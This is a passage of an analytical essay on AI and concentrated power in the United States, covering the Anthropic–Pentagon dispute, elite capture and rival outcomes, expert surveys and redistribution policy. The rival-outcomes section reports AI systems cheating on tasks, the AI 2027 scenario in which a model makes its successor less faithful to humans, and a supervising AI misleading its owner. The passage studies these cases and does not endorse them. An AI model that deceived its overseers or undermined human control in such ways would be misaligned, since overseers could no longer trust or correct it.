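Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed this on 18 November. No decision had been reported by 3 December. Morse expects a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). But the court has just declined to reconsider a ruling that let the administration expand fast-track deportations (Lotshaw, *DC Circ. Won't Rehear Expedited Removal Case*, 2026).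 For now, the department can keep Claude out of its supply chain. Michael said on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

The appeals court's reasoning could affect every AI company. Any model might refuse an instruction, and if that possibility is enough to exclude its maker, companies have a strong reason to sell the government AI that never refuses. Purchasing rules could then remove the restraint that soldiers and officials provide by refusing orders. Barak separately expects heavy pressure to use models that refuse less in classified work. In MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, 17 former officials warn that no company could keep a safety promise if the department could punish any safeguard it disliked.

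Competition made it easier for the Pentagon to get around Anthropic's refusal. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break. Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic* reports that by 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use AI from xAI, Google and six other companies in classified systems. Hadshar had feared this would happen to a company that refused alone.

### Money, contracts and access

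AI companies and their owners spent heavily on the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, a political group that favours light regulation of AI, said it raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who also gave $25 million to a group supporting Trump. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta planned to spend $65 million on state elections. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports more regulation. These sums total less than the roughly $290 million Elon Musk spent on the 2024 elections, mostly to help Trump.

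Showing what the money bought is much harder. Much of the industry supported a plan to stop states from regulating AI, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 against it in July 2025. That December, Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Acting alone, he gave companies part of what they had failed to get from Congress. But Trump had opposed strict AI rules before most of these donations, and donors tend to support politicians who already agree with them, so the link between the donations and the order is a guess.

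Some industry leaders also have direct access to military planning. In September 2026 Hegseth set up Project Meridian to recommend future weapons and technologies. Its leaders include Musk, whose companies sell to the Pentagon, and Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril. Three watchdog groups sued, arguing that the project breaks a law requiring open meetings and balanced membership. On 23 November a judge called its work "entirely opaque and closed to the public" and ordered it to keep its records, according to IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026). Nobody has shown that Musk or Luckey steered a decision towards their own companies, but the closed meetings would make this difficult to detect.

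The government also has influence over the companies. Palantir earned about two-fifths of its 2025 revenue from the US government, so it would risk a large share of its income by offending its biggest customer. Anthropic's contract with the Defense Department was worth at most $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year. Anthropic could afford to lose that, since it was about 0.15% of the $65 billion in annualised revenue that Reuters reported in August. Hegseth's wider ban was far more dangerous, because Amazon and Google supply much of Anthropic's computing power and also work for the military. Lin ruled that Hegseth had no authority to impose it.

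On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The Associated Press said the companies had agreed to "self-police". Trump called the accord morally binding, but no court can enforce it. The promises cover how the companies run themselves, so they do little to limit what the government does with AI.

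Five days later, Trump put Clayton in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". Clayton also oversees the intelligence agencies, which are customers of the same companies. Signing the accord didn't settle Anthropic's dispute, since Michael was still calling the company a risk seven weeks later.

### What still restrains the government

Courts have ruled against the administration several times, but slowly. Agencies began dropping Claude within hours of Trump's order, and Lin's ruling came six months later. A company with billions of dollars can wait that long, but someone ICE deports because of a bad match may never get a hearing that would reveal the mistake.

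Anthropic survived partly because it had other customers and investors. Its stock market listing on 19 November raised $81.3 billion, more than any previous listing, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The company says the dispute has cost it billions in lost business. Other companies might still decide it is safer to agree.

States can regulate AI companies, and California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring AI developers to be more open. States can also regulate their own police, for example by barring them from sharing camera data with ICE. But they can't control what federal agencies buy or how those agencies use it, and the Justice Department may persuade courts to strike down some state laws.

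Elections still change who holds power. Democratic majorities will take over Congress in January 2027, which will let Trump's opponents hold hearings and refuse to fund surveillance, though he can veto their bills. But a change of party doesn't guarantee less surveillance. Some senior Democrats have urged Republicans to renew Section 702 before the new Congress begins. Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, warned the administration that a renewal in early 2027 would look very different.

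The American elite is also openly divided. Former military leaders, 149 former judges, technology trade groups and Catholic theologians filed briefs supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. So did employees of OpenAI and Google, which were competing for the same work. These employees have some power to object because AI companies still need them, but that power will shrink if AI takes over AI research.

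Public dislike of AI gives politicians another reason to act. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and only 10% were more excited than concerned. But people who dislike chatbots or data centres may not mind AI that helps deport immigrants. A politician could respond to much of this dislike by taxing AI companies, without restricting the government's own AI systems.

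### How experts rate American democracy

The V-Dem Institute in Sweden lowered its liberal democracy score for the United States by 24% in its March 2026 report, and the country fell from 20th to 51st place out of 179. V-Dem reclassified it from a liberal democracy to an electoral democracy, where elections are still real but checks on the government are weaker. Freedom House, an American organisation, lowered its score only from 84 to 81 out of 100 and still rates the country as free.

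V-Dem and Freedom House measure different things. V-Dem asks several experts questions about each country, then uses a statistical model to combine their answers and adjust for differences in how strictly they judge. Its liberal democracy index gives a lot of weight to whether courts and the legislature limit the executive. Freedom House's analysts score each country from 0 to 4 on 25 questions about political rights and civil liberties. If a president ignored Congress but left elections and most private life alone, the country's V-Dem score would therefore fall more than its Freedom House score.

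Both depend on judgement, which some political scientists distrust. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued that news coverage may have made experts gloomier. They looked at more objective signs, such as how often governments lose elections, and found little evidence that democracy was declining worldwide. Other researchers replied that these signs don't show whether a leader is weakening the courts or the press between elections. American evidence fits both sides. The president's party has just lost control of Congress, but Lin found that the president's government had punished a company for its speech.

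### Two routes to control

In China, the Communist Party already controls the police, the courts and the largest companies, so AI mainly helps it use the power it has. No single group in the United States has that much power. The most plausible route to a similar outcome there is a partnership between a president who wants to avoid the usual checks on presidential power and a few companies that want contracts, light regulation and protection from rivals.

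| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Likely holders of power | Party leaders and security chiefs | A president and a few company heads |
| Main sources of data | Police records, informants, companies that must cooperate | Data brokers, other agencies, local police cameras |
| A company that resists | The state disciplines its founder | The government excludes it and buys from a rival |
| Main restraint | Rivals within the party, fear of unrest | Elections, courts, Congress and states |

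The treatment of Jack Ma and Dario Amodei, who both criticised their governments, shows how far apart China and the United States still are. Ma's share sale did not go ahead, and he disappeared from public view for months. Amodei sued his government, won one case and lost another, and sold shares in his company while the second case continued.

A similar outcome in the United States could start with a war or a large terrorist attack. The president would declare an emergency and ask AI companies to connect their systems to tax, health, immigration and location records. Most would agree because the request was lawful or because a competitor would accept if they didn't. The government would use the AI on suspected terrorists first, then on people who obstruct immigration agents, then on the organisers of protests. Elections would continue, but opposition groups would lose donors and volunteers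 who were afraid the government would keep a file on them.

Most of the tools needed for a similar outcome in the United States exist or are close to existing, and the law allows the first steps. The later steps would still require many officials, company employees and judges to cooperate. A president would also have to keep winning elections or find a way around them, which Chinese leaders have never had to do. If a government used these systems to watch its opponents and then lost an election to them, those opponents would control the systems. This gives both parties a reason to limit the systems, as long as each expects to be out of power again.

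## Are these the most natural outcomes?

Some writers call elite capture or authoritarian control the natural result of powerful AI. They could mean that it will happen if nobody acts, that it is more likely than any other single outcome, or that it needs fewer new assumptions than the alternatives. The first can be true even when the second is false. For example, milk on a hot stove boils over if nobody does anything, but it probably won't if a cook is standing next to it.

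Most of the claims are about what happens if nobody acts, and some are narrower than they sound. Hadshar's claim that "by default, less money will go to workers" is about income. She calls extreme power concentration "far from guaranteed" and gives reasons why power might stay distributed by default. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) also uses "by default" for the claim that money will stop flowing mainly to workers if AI replaces their labour.

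The blog post *Are we headed towards a stable dystopia?* goes much further, describing a future in which armed robots protect the rich, the public lives on a minimal basic income, and nobody's social position ever changes again. It calls this a "high-probability outcome" and "probably the default, but not frozen in stone", but gives no numerical estimate.

In an essay on the blog Windows on Theory, Boaz Barak disputes that elite capture is the most likely bad outcome. He guesses that if powerful AI turns out badly, it will be because many smaller problems combined into what he calls a "hot mess". He also thinks things will more likely than not go well.

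Much of elite capture's appeal as a prediction is that it needs the fewest assumptions, though few people say so outright. It requires only obedient AI and people who behave much as they do now, whereas an AI takeover requires AI to pursue goals that nobody gave it.

Elite capture is fairly likely if governments do nothing about mass job losses. But some voters, courts and tax offices would react without any special campaign. Whether elite capture is the default depends on whether those reactions count as intervention. If they are instead part of the default, elite capture happens only when they fail.

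### The argument in five steps

The case for elite capture as the default has five premises:

1. AI replaces most human labour.
2. A small group keeps control of the strongest AI.
3. The public loses the leverage it had as workers, taxpayers and soldiers.
4. The people in control don't choose to share their income and power.
5. No institution corrects this in time.

A similar argument applies to authoritarian control, except that AI has to replace only the police, soldiers and officials a ruler depends on. Most other people could still have jobs.

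Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, warn that evidence for one step in a chain like this doesn't automatically support the rest. For example, the labour share could fall to almost nothing while voters still taxed the owners heavily. People could also hand many decisions to AI while keeping the ability to take them back. Sienicki and Sienicki call a loss of influence permanent only if people have no realistic way to recover it, which can be true even of prosperous people.

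AI might not replace most labour for a long time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) presents four kinds of scenario, developed by the OECD, for progress up to 2030 and treats them all as plausible. In one, progress stalls after 2025, and AI can quickly do tasks that take people hours but is unreliable and needs detailed instructions and checking. Progress continued into 2026, when an OpenAI model refuted the old geometry conjecture, but it could still stall later.

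Control of the strongest AI could also spread. Hadshar cites an estimate that Grok 4 cost $480 million to train, which few organisations can afford. But she notes that more companies might compete if developers relied less on expensive training and more on giving models extra computing power while they work on a problem.

There are also good reasons to keep powerful AI in a few hands. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) accepts that this might reduce terrorism, even though it could worsen inequality of power. Governments may well impose restrictions too. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would block or limit the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

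### Why nobody has to plan it

An executive who replaces staff with cheaper AI is doing her job, and so is a minister who listens to the biggest taxpayers or an official who keeps a dangerous model secret. Elite capture could result from many such decisions, even if no one means harm and no AI malfunctions.

Kulveit and colleagues describe several incentives that already push in this direction. For workers, employers must follow minimum wage and safety laws and pay social security contributions, but AI has few equivalent costs. If a clerk earns $50,000 and costs another $5,000 in payroll taxes, an employer saves $2,000 by using AI that does the same work for $53,000, even though the AI costs more than the clerk's salary.

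People may also react before AI can do the work. A student who expects AI to replace translators within ten years won't train to become one, and translation agencies will stop training beginners. The resulting shortage of translators gives customers another reason to use AI.

Competition makes it hard for individual owners to resist replacing their workers with AI. An owner who keeps her workers on out of loyalty may lose her customers to a rival who doesn't. Her goodwill then makes little difference unless the law makes her competitors keep their workers too.

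Once a small group is ahead, its advantage could grow. Wealth buys political influence, which protects wealth, and control over information makes it harder for other people to notice what is happening. AI that improves AI could also turn a short lead into a long one. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, and power concentration and secret progress were among the most frequent concerns.

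But researchers disagree about how strong this feedback would be. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading AI companies. In the 2023 survey that Hadshar cites, the median researcher gave a 20% chance of explosive progress two years after machines reach human level.

Existing incentives also spread AI, because companies earn more by selling a model to many customers than by keeping it to themselves. Barak notes that nearly a billion people use ChatGPT. Wide access gives people useful tools, but not a share of the companies' profits or a say in how the companies use their best models.

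### How the US–China race could concentrate power

Rivalry between the United States and China could make several of the premises true at once. If each government fears that the other will gain a decisive lead, it has reason to keep its best models secret and to bring the companies that make them under central control. Secrecy makes it harder for courts, legislators and journalists to find out what the people in control are doing. Citizens may put up with this if they think the alternative is losing to the other country. In Hadshar's Apex AI story, fear of China leads to the classified council and helps protect the company from the president.

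Barak describes another way this could begin. Job losses turn Americans against AI, and data centre construction slows. Computing power becomes scarce, so companies reserve it for their most profitable clients. A terrorist group then uses AI in an attack, and the government panics and stops the general release of new models. Only the AI companies and national security agencies can use the best ones. China stops releasing its models openly and starts a secret programme. Eventually one side believes it has a temporary lead and is tempted to strike first.

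Barak presents this as an example of a hot mess, and it could end in war. But well before any war, very few people control AI, even though nobody intended that at the start.

The US government has already cut off access to commercial models. On 12 June 2026, it used export controls to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The order was much milder than the restrictions Barak imagines because it covered only foreigners.

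People who worry about concentrated power may still want to win the AI race. Barak does, because he thinks a world dominated by China would not be free unless China's government changed. He also notes that China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, so he doesn't think export controls will be enough to keep America ahead. Someone who agrees with him might accept more central control at home to avoid domination from abroad, and Chinese leaders can make the same argument about the United States.

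Rivalry can also limit the concentration of power, since neither country can easily dominate the world while the other is strong. In the past, it sometimes forced governments to share power at home. Britain's electorate grew from about 8 million to 21 million in 1918, after a war that needed millions of soldiers and factory workers. If armies and laboratories were automated, rivalry wouldn't give ordinary people the same bargaining power.

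### How likely is the whole chain?

Suppose AI replaces most labour, and each of the other four premises has a 70% chance of being true. If the premises are independent, the chance that all four hold is 0.7⁴, or 24%. If the chance that AI replaces most labour is also only 70%, the chance that all five hold is 17%.

An outcome with a 24% chance could still be the most likely one. If there were four other possible outcomes, each with a 19% chance, it would be more likely than any one of them, but there would be a 76% chance that something else happened.

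However, the premises probably aren't independent. A fast, secretive race would make narrow control more likely and give institutions less time to respond. Suppose such a race has a 50% chance of happening, and each of the four premises has a 90% chance of being true if it happens and a 50% chance if it doesn't. Each premise still has a 70% chance overall, but the chance that all four hold rises to 36%, the average of 66% with the race and 6% without it.

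Some premises could also make others less likely. If millions of people lost their jobs within a year, voters might force the government to act while it still needed them, whereas slower job losses might never provoke a strong reaction.

All these numbers are invented, and multiplying them can mislead because splitting an argument into more steps can make it look weaker. The calculation also covers only one route. A government could use AI to suppress its opponents without replacing most workers, so the chance of some form of extreme concentration is higher than the chance of this particular chain.

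### What past reforms suggest

Past reforms are a reason to doubt that the powerful would refuse to share. In 1832 Britain let only a minority of men vote, but by 1928 nearly all adults could. Germany introduced compulsory health insurance for many workers in 1883 and old-age pensions in 1889, and other countries later built their own welfare states. The people in charge made most of these changes through existing institutions, without first being overthrown.

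In most of these cases, though, those in power needed or feared the people who benefited, as Acemoglu and Robinson's account of concessions would predict. The German chancellor Otto von Bismarck, for example, wanted to draw workers away from the socialists.

Switzerland fits this explanation less well. In 1959 Swiss men voted by two to one against letting women vote in national elections, and in 1971 they approved it by about the same margin. The country had relied on women's work all along, and women were not threatening a revolution. The main change was in what men thought was fair. This suggests that people can share power without being forced to, although Swiss women had to wait decades longer than women in most of Europe.

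People can also lose rights while others still need their work. In Louisiana, the number of registered Black voters fell from more than 130,000 in 1896 to about 1,300 in 1904, after the state adopted a new constitution designed to exclude them. The state's farms depended on Black workers throughout. Congress did not pass an effective remedy until the Voting Rights Act of 1965.

These cases are good evidence that the powerful sometimes share, but they are less reassuring about whether institutions would act in time. Britain took 96 years to go from its first major voting reform to equal voting rights for men and women, and Louisiana's Black citizens waited more than 60 years for a remedy. Powerful AI could remove people's bargaining power much faster.

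### The rival outcomes

Elite capture and authoritarian control have at least four rivals, and each would leave power in different hands:

| Outcome | Who ends up with power | What it requires besides powerful AI |
|---|---|---|
| Elite capture or authoritarian control | A few people | AI that obeys them, and institutions that fail to stop them |
| AI takeover | AI systems | AI that pursues its own goals and overcomes human control |
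| Gradual disempowerment | Increasingly AI systems | Pressure on everyone, including owners, to hand over decisions |
| Wide distribution | Most people | Competition or government action that spreads AI and its benefits |
| Hot mess | Hard to predict | Several smaller failures that make each other worse |

In an AI takeover, the elite would lose power along with everyone else. Barak discusses the scenario *AI 2027*, in which each generation of AI helps build the next until one deliberately makes its successor less faithful to humans. He thinks this is possible but less likely than it once seemed, because current models fail in ways related to the task they were given. They may cheat to complete it, for example, but they don't generally pretend to work on it while secretly pursuing a different plan. He accepts that more capable models might do so. Hadshar's organisation, 80,000 Hours, still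 ranks AI takeover as the most pressing problem, above power concentration. That ranking reflects how likely a takeover is, how much is at stake and how much people can do about it.

Gradual disempowerment is the hardest rival to tell apart from elite capture. Kulveit and colleagues start from the same premise, that economies and governments serve people partly because they need human work. They add that people also steer the economy by choosing what to buy, and would lose much of that influence if they lost their wages.

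This resembles the intelligence curse, and the post about a stable dystopia treats the two as the same scenario. But Kulveit and his co-authors think much power could pass to AI systems rather than to a few humans, because AI would work too fast and on too large a scale for people to oversee it.

Suppose a company's AI makes 10,000 decisions a day and the owner checks 20 of them. A competitor checks none and responds to customers faster. The owner can stop checking or lose business, and if she stops, she still owns the company but no longer really runs it. The same could happen to a president whose AI ran the army and the civil service. An elite that had taken power from everyone else could then lose control itself.

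Unlike gradual disempowerment, elite capture therefore assumes that owners and rulers can still direct their AI when it does nearly everything. This weakens the case that elite capture is the simplest outcome. But the assumption is reasonable if AI reports honestly. Heads of large companies already control thousands of decisions they never see, by setting goals and asking to hear about problems. An owner could have one AI system supervise the others in the same way. She would lose control if the supervisor misled her, or if her instructions were too vague to settle important decisions.

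In the worst case that Kulveit and colleagues describe, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy. The elite would probably be the last to reach that point.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, notes that they assume technological progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. That is a strong assumption, because mass unemployment could provoke bans on AI, and a war could destroy chip factories. An interruption might give people time to recover some influence, or it might cause a different disaster.

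Wide distribution could happen if AI turns out to be less powerful than many people expect, or if competition keeps giving the public better models. Hadshar adds that AI could make direct democracy easier by helping governments find out what large numbers of people want. People would also need a secure income, since they can't earn a living from access to a good model if everyone else has it too.

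Barak compares the hot mess to the First World War, which became a four-year global conflict that no participant had intended. AI could plausibly go wrong in this way, but he describes the hot mess partly as a catch-all, and a broad category tends to seem more likely than a specific one. Elite capture has the same problem. If it had a 24% chance, splitting it equally into rule by company owners and rule by politicians would give each 12%, and some other outcome might then be the most likely. So calling an outcome the most likely means little without a list of the alternatives.

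### What experts expect

Most AI researchers are worried about inequality and authoritarian control. AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed them since 2016, published its newest survey in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, between 69% and 72% of respondents thought that each of three dangers over the next 30 years deserved substantial or extreme concern: authoritarian governments using AI to control their populations, growing inequality, and dangerous groups getting hold of powerful tools. For powerful AI with badly chosen goals, the figure was 46%.

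The results for 2023 were similar, with 73% concerned about authoritarian control and 71% about inequality. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports those results, says that researchers may have been concerned about a danger because it was likely, because it would be disastrous, or both. The percentages therefore don't measure how likely researchers thought these outcomes were, as someone can be extremely concerned about an outcome with a 5% chance.

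The newest survey also had a response rate of only 10% and, by its own account, probably included too few people from the leading AI companies. Researchers did give a median probability of 10% to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. That estimate doesn't measure the risk of elite capture either, because under elite capture a few humans would still be in charge.

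They gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, five years earlier than in the 2023 survey. They gave the same chance that every occupation would be automated by 2098. Someone who plans around the later date will think there is far more time to prevent elite capture.

The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, surveyed 350 experts. Almost 70% thought the leading AI companies would be the most powerful nonstate actors by 2035, and 75% expected nonstate actors to gain leverage over the state. The experts' main concerns included democratic backsliding and companies' influence over their regulators. However, a company could be the most powerful nonstate actor and still have to obey a government.

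For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 to estimate the probabilities of different levels of harm from each of 24 AI risks within five years. On average, the experts gave power centralisation a more than 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm even if governments and companies took practical precautions. Their average estimate for inequality and unemployment was also above 10%. Without new precautions, they gave competition between AI developers or states a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm.

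These figures are a poor estimate of elite capture because "catastrophic" covered very different outcomes. It included both a global collapse of democracy and $100 billion in financial losses, which is less than a thousandth of world output. Unemployment could cause losses on that scale without changing who governs. Saeri and colleagues also warn that the figures summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies.

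The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how many of the world's ten largest economies would count as authoritarian in 2040 on the Economist Intelligence Unit's index. Two do now, China and Russia, and the median expert expected roughly the same number in 2040. The median expert also gave about a 25% chance that at least two of the other eight would have joined them by then if AI progress is rapid, meaning that by 2030 AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

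If those eight countries were equally likely to become authoritarian, and independent of one another, the forecast would imply about a 12% chance for each. In reality, some are much more vulnerable than others, and one country's failure could make another's more likely, so the figure for the United States could be much higher or lower. The forecast also includes authoritarian turns unrelated to AI. Even so, these experts think rapid AI progress would make the failure of large democracies considerably more likely, though they still expect most of them to survive until 2040.

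## What could keep income and power spread out?

Elite capture requires owners to keep most of what AI earns. Authoritarian control requires a ruler to have obedient AI, information about everyone and few people able to check on the government. Governments and AI companies could remove any of these conditions, but most of the ways to do so would leave them with less money or power. People have a better chance of getting them to act while they can still strike, refuse orders or vote a government out.

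### Taxing what AI earns

About a third of what an employer spends on a worker goes to tax, according to *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026). If AI does the job instead, the money becomes profit or higher share prices, which governments tax much less. A tax on owners could replace the lost revenue and pay for a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone without conditions.

Suppose a country wants to pay every resident $18,000 a year and raise all of it from owners' income. At first, output is $90,000 per person and owners receive 40% of it. AI then triples output and raises the owners' share to 75%.

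| | Before AI | After AI, same payment | After AI, payment rises with output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per person | $90,000 | $270,000 | $270,000 |
| Owners' income per person | $36,000 | $202,500 | $202,500 |
| Basic income | $18,000 | $18,000 | $54,000 |
| Tax rate needed on owners' income | 50% | 9% | 27% |

A tax of 50% on top of existing taxes would be very hard to collect, but 9% would be quite ordinary. The 9% rate depends on growth, though. If owners' share rose to 75% and output stayed at $90,000, the original payment would again require 27%. The 9% would also become 27% if owners had to spend two-thirds of their income replacing worn-out chips and machines, and only the rest were taxable.

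Countries that import their AI would have more trouble raising this revenue. If foreigners owned half the capital and the government couldn't tax their share, it would have to tax domestic owners at 18% instead of 9% to raise the same amount.

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, consider an economy where AI and robots can do virtually all valuable work, which would require more than powerful AI. They recommend relying mainly on consumption taxes at first, while people still consume most of what the economy produces. With a 25% consumption tax, someone with $100 can buy $80 worth of goods today, or invest the money at 10% and buy $88 worth next year. Waiting still gets them 10% more goods, so the tax doesn't discourage investment. A 50% tax on investment income would cut that return to 5%.

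But a consumption tax collects little from owners who spend very little of their income. Someone who earns $10 billion and spends $10 million on goods would pay $2.5 million, or 0.025% of their income. Korinek and Lockwood accept that consumption taxes would no longer be enough if AI systems, or a few owners who already have everything they want, reinvested nearly all they earned. Governments would then have to tax the capital itself.

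They compare taxing capital to harvesting a growing tree. Taking too much slows its growth, and taking too little delays benefits people could have now. In their simplest model, the best yearly tax on capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4%. If growth is fast and people are less willing to wait, the best rate rises to about 11%. Korinek holds an unpaid position on Anthropic's economic advisory council, but the company had no input into the analysis.

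*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) favors taxing capital from the start more strongly than Korinek and Lockwood do, because capital is much more unequally distributed than the ability to work. Its model shows how each tax would affect inequality, but doesn't calculate how much investment the tax would discourage. The two papers disagree largely because Korinek and Lockwood's model does calculate this.

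Both papers give reasons for caution about a "token tax", a charge on each unit of text that AI processes. Korinek and Lockwood would apply it only to consumers, since taxing businesses would discourage them from using AI productively. Growiec and colleagues expect it to raise less and less revenue. In their model, AI software becomes so plentiful that it earns almost nothing, while chips and robots stay scarce and earn nearly all the income. But a customer's bill for AI covers chips and electricity as well as software, so revenue from a tax on the whole bill might fall less than they predict.

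*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* reports that Palmer Luckey, the founder of Anduril, objects that a token tax would make foreign models more attractive and require monitoring how people use AI. The monitoring is a serious drawback because a government could use the records to watch its opponents.

The same three economists argue in *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) that a tax on AI becomes worthwhile once office workers start considering switching to manual jobs, which could happen soon.

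Legislatures would have to pass any of these taxes. Preferably, several countries would do so at once, because owners can move capital and profits abroad. They can't move land, but land and other natural resources earn only a small share of income. Growiec and colleagues also describe a proposal for governments to cap the production of robots and computing power, auction permits to build them and share the revenue among citizens. Companies would pay before they built anything, so it would be harder for them to avoid paying by hiding income later. The scheme would need an international agreement and close inspection of factories.

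### Paying people or giving them shares

A basic income lasts only as long as the government keeps choosing to pay it. The US Congress let its expanded child tax credit lapse after one year. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, but in 2016 the governor vetoed about half the money, which cut the payment from roughly $2,050 to $1,022. The state's supreme court upheld the veto.

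A fixed payment can also shrink relative to the economy without anyone cancelling it. In the example, $18,000 is 20% of output per person before AI and less than 7% afterwards. Growiec and colleagues suggest linking basic income to income from capital, and expect capital owners to lobby for slower increases.

The alternative is universal basic capital, which gives everyone a share in the companies or funds that earn the income. One design would require large companies to transfer some shares to a public fund, which would then issue equal, non-tradable shares in itself to every citizen. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a similar proposal by Bearer-Friend and Polcz for AI companies to pay a tax in shares. If a company with 100 million shares issued another 5 million to the fund, the public would own 4.8% of the company.

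In the example, a fund that owned 9% of all capital and paid out all its income could provide the $18,000 after AI had tripled output. Before AI, it would have needed to own half the country's capital.

Ownership is harder to cancel than a benefit. A government can end a benefit by not paying it, but to take someone's shares it has to seize property, and the owner can challenge the seizure in court. Even so, Argentina nationalised the private pension accounts of millions of workers in 2008, and a government that ignored its courts could do the same to capital accounts. Ownership therefore protects people better against budget cuts than against a dictator.

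People could also lose their shares by selling them. In 1992 Russia began giving citizens vouchers that they could exchange for shares in state companies. Many sold theirs cheaply, and ownership became concentrated. Growiec and colleagues would therefore ban people from selling or accumulating basic capital.

They add that basic capital would grow automatically with the economy's capital. That is true only if the fund reinvests or keeps receiving new shares. Suppose the fund starts with 9% of the economy's capital and pays out everything it earns, while private owners reinvest and their capital grows by 18% a year. After ten years, the fund would hold less than 2%. People would still receive their $18,000, but the private owners would have far more.

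Giving people shares in a public fund may also fail to spread political power. If officials cast all the votes attached to the fund's shares, the public receives the income, but the government gains control over companies. The US government took a stake of about 10% in the chip company Intel in August 2025 and agreed not to seek a board seat. A fund could similarly limit its influence by not using its votes, or it could let citizens direct them.

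Korinek and Lockwood favor public shareholdings as insurance. The shares become much more valuable if AI replaces most workers, which is when people need the income. They pay little if AI disappoints, but people then still have their wages. A government has to acquire the shares early, though, because their price will rise as investors come to expect AI to replace most workers.

AI companies could also promise in advance to share exceptionally high profits, an arrangement researchers call a windfall clause. This would help only if a company made those profits and kept its promise. With the 1% profit margins in Goldstein and Salib's scenario, a company could be enormous and still never earn enough profit to trigger the clause.

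*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) proposes that journalists, researchers, artists and others negotiate as groups over the use of their work in AI. A single writer has little to withhold, but a whole profession could refuse to license new material until companies paid. Governments would have to confirm that this didn't break competition law. Collective bargaining would preserve some of the leverage people lose when companies stop needing their labour, but only while AI companies need new human material.

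People who lose jobs may need help before any of these schemes could provide it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June 2026, Amodei supports basic income or capital accounts if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour. As earlier steps, he suggests tax breaks for employers who avoid layoffs, and wage insurance, under which someone who moved from a $60,000 job to a $40,000 one could receive the missing $20,000 for a time. These measures could slow job losses, but they wouldn't help people who couldn't find another job.

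### Limiting what governments can do with AI

Amodei's essay also proposes four limits on the American government's use of AI. He had a stake in the subject, because Anthropic was suing the government over its military contract when he published the essay, but most of the limits would restrict Anthropic's own customers.

He would require autonomous weapons, and the systems that coordinate them, to respond to court orders, legislation and senior human overseers. A court or legal panel might hold an off switch, or designers might train the weapons to look for legitimate authority. This could restore some of the restraint that is lost when machines replace soldiers who might refuse orders. Congress would have to pass the rule, and the military would have to demand compliance from suppliers.

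An off switch helps only if the person holding it finds out about a coup in time to use it. Judge Lin took 17 days to grant Anthropic a temporary order against the government, but a coup could be over in a day. The military would also worry about an enemy stealing the switch, so it would want very few people to have it. A president could try to replace those people with loyalists.

Amodei would ban fully autonomous weapons inside the United States, for the police as well as the armed forces. This would close a gap in the law, because the Posse Comitatus Act doesn't cover civilian agencies. The military would still own such weapons for use abroad, and a president could order them home in an emergency. But with a clear ban, an engineer told to prepare drones for use against a crowd in Chicago would know that the order was illegal.

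Closing the data-broker gap would stop agencies from buying information they would otherwise need a warrant to get. It would also make it much harder to build profiles like the teacher's of everyone at once. Congress would have to pass the ban for federal agencies, and states could restrict their own police. The ban would also need to limit sharing between agencies, because it would fail if they passed each other data they already had, as the IRS did when it gave addresses to ICE.

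Amodei's most unusual proposal is that anyone facing government action, such as a tax investigation or a lawsuit, should have access to AI at least as capable as the government's. Suppose a tax office uses AI to find 300 possible errors in a small charity's accounts. An accountant might need weeks to answer them all, but an AI as good as the tax office's could do it in an hour. This would make it harder for a government to wear opponents down with legally valid cases. Amodei suggests basing the right on existing guarantees of fair procedure or legal representation.

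The government already has to provide lawyers for poor defendants in serious criminal cases, but those lawyers often have too many clients. AI lawyers wouldn't have that problem because they are cheap to copy. But the charity still wouldn't have the government's data, so it might win its own case without learning that the tax office had targeted only charities that criticised the president.

### Should AI refuse to help with a power grab?

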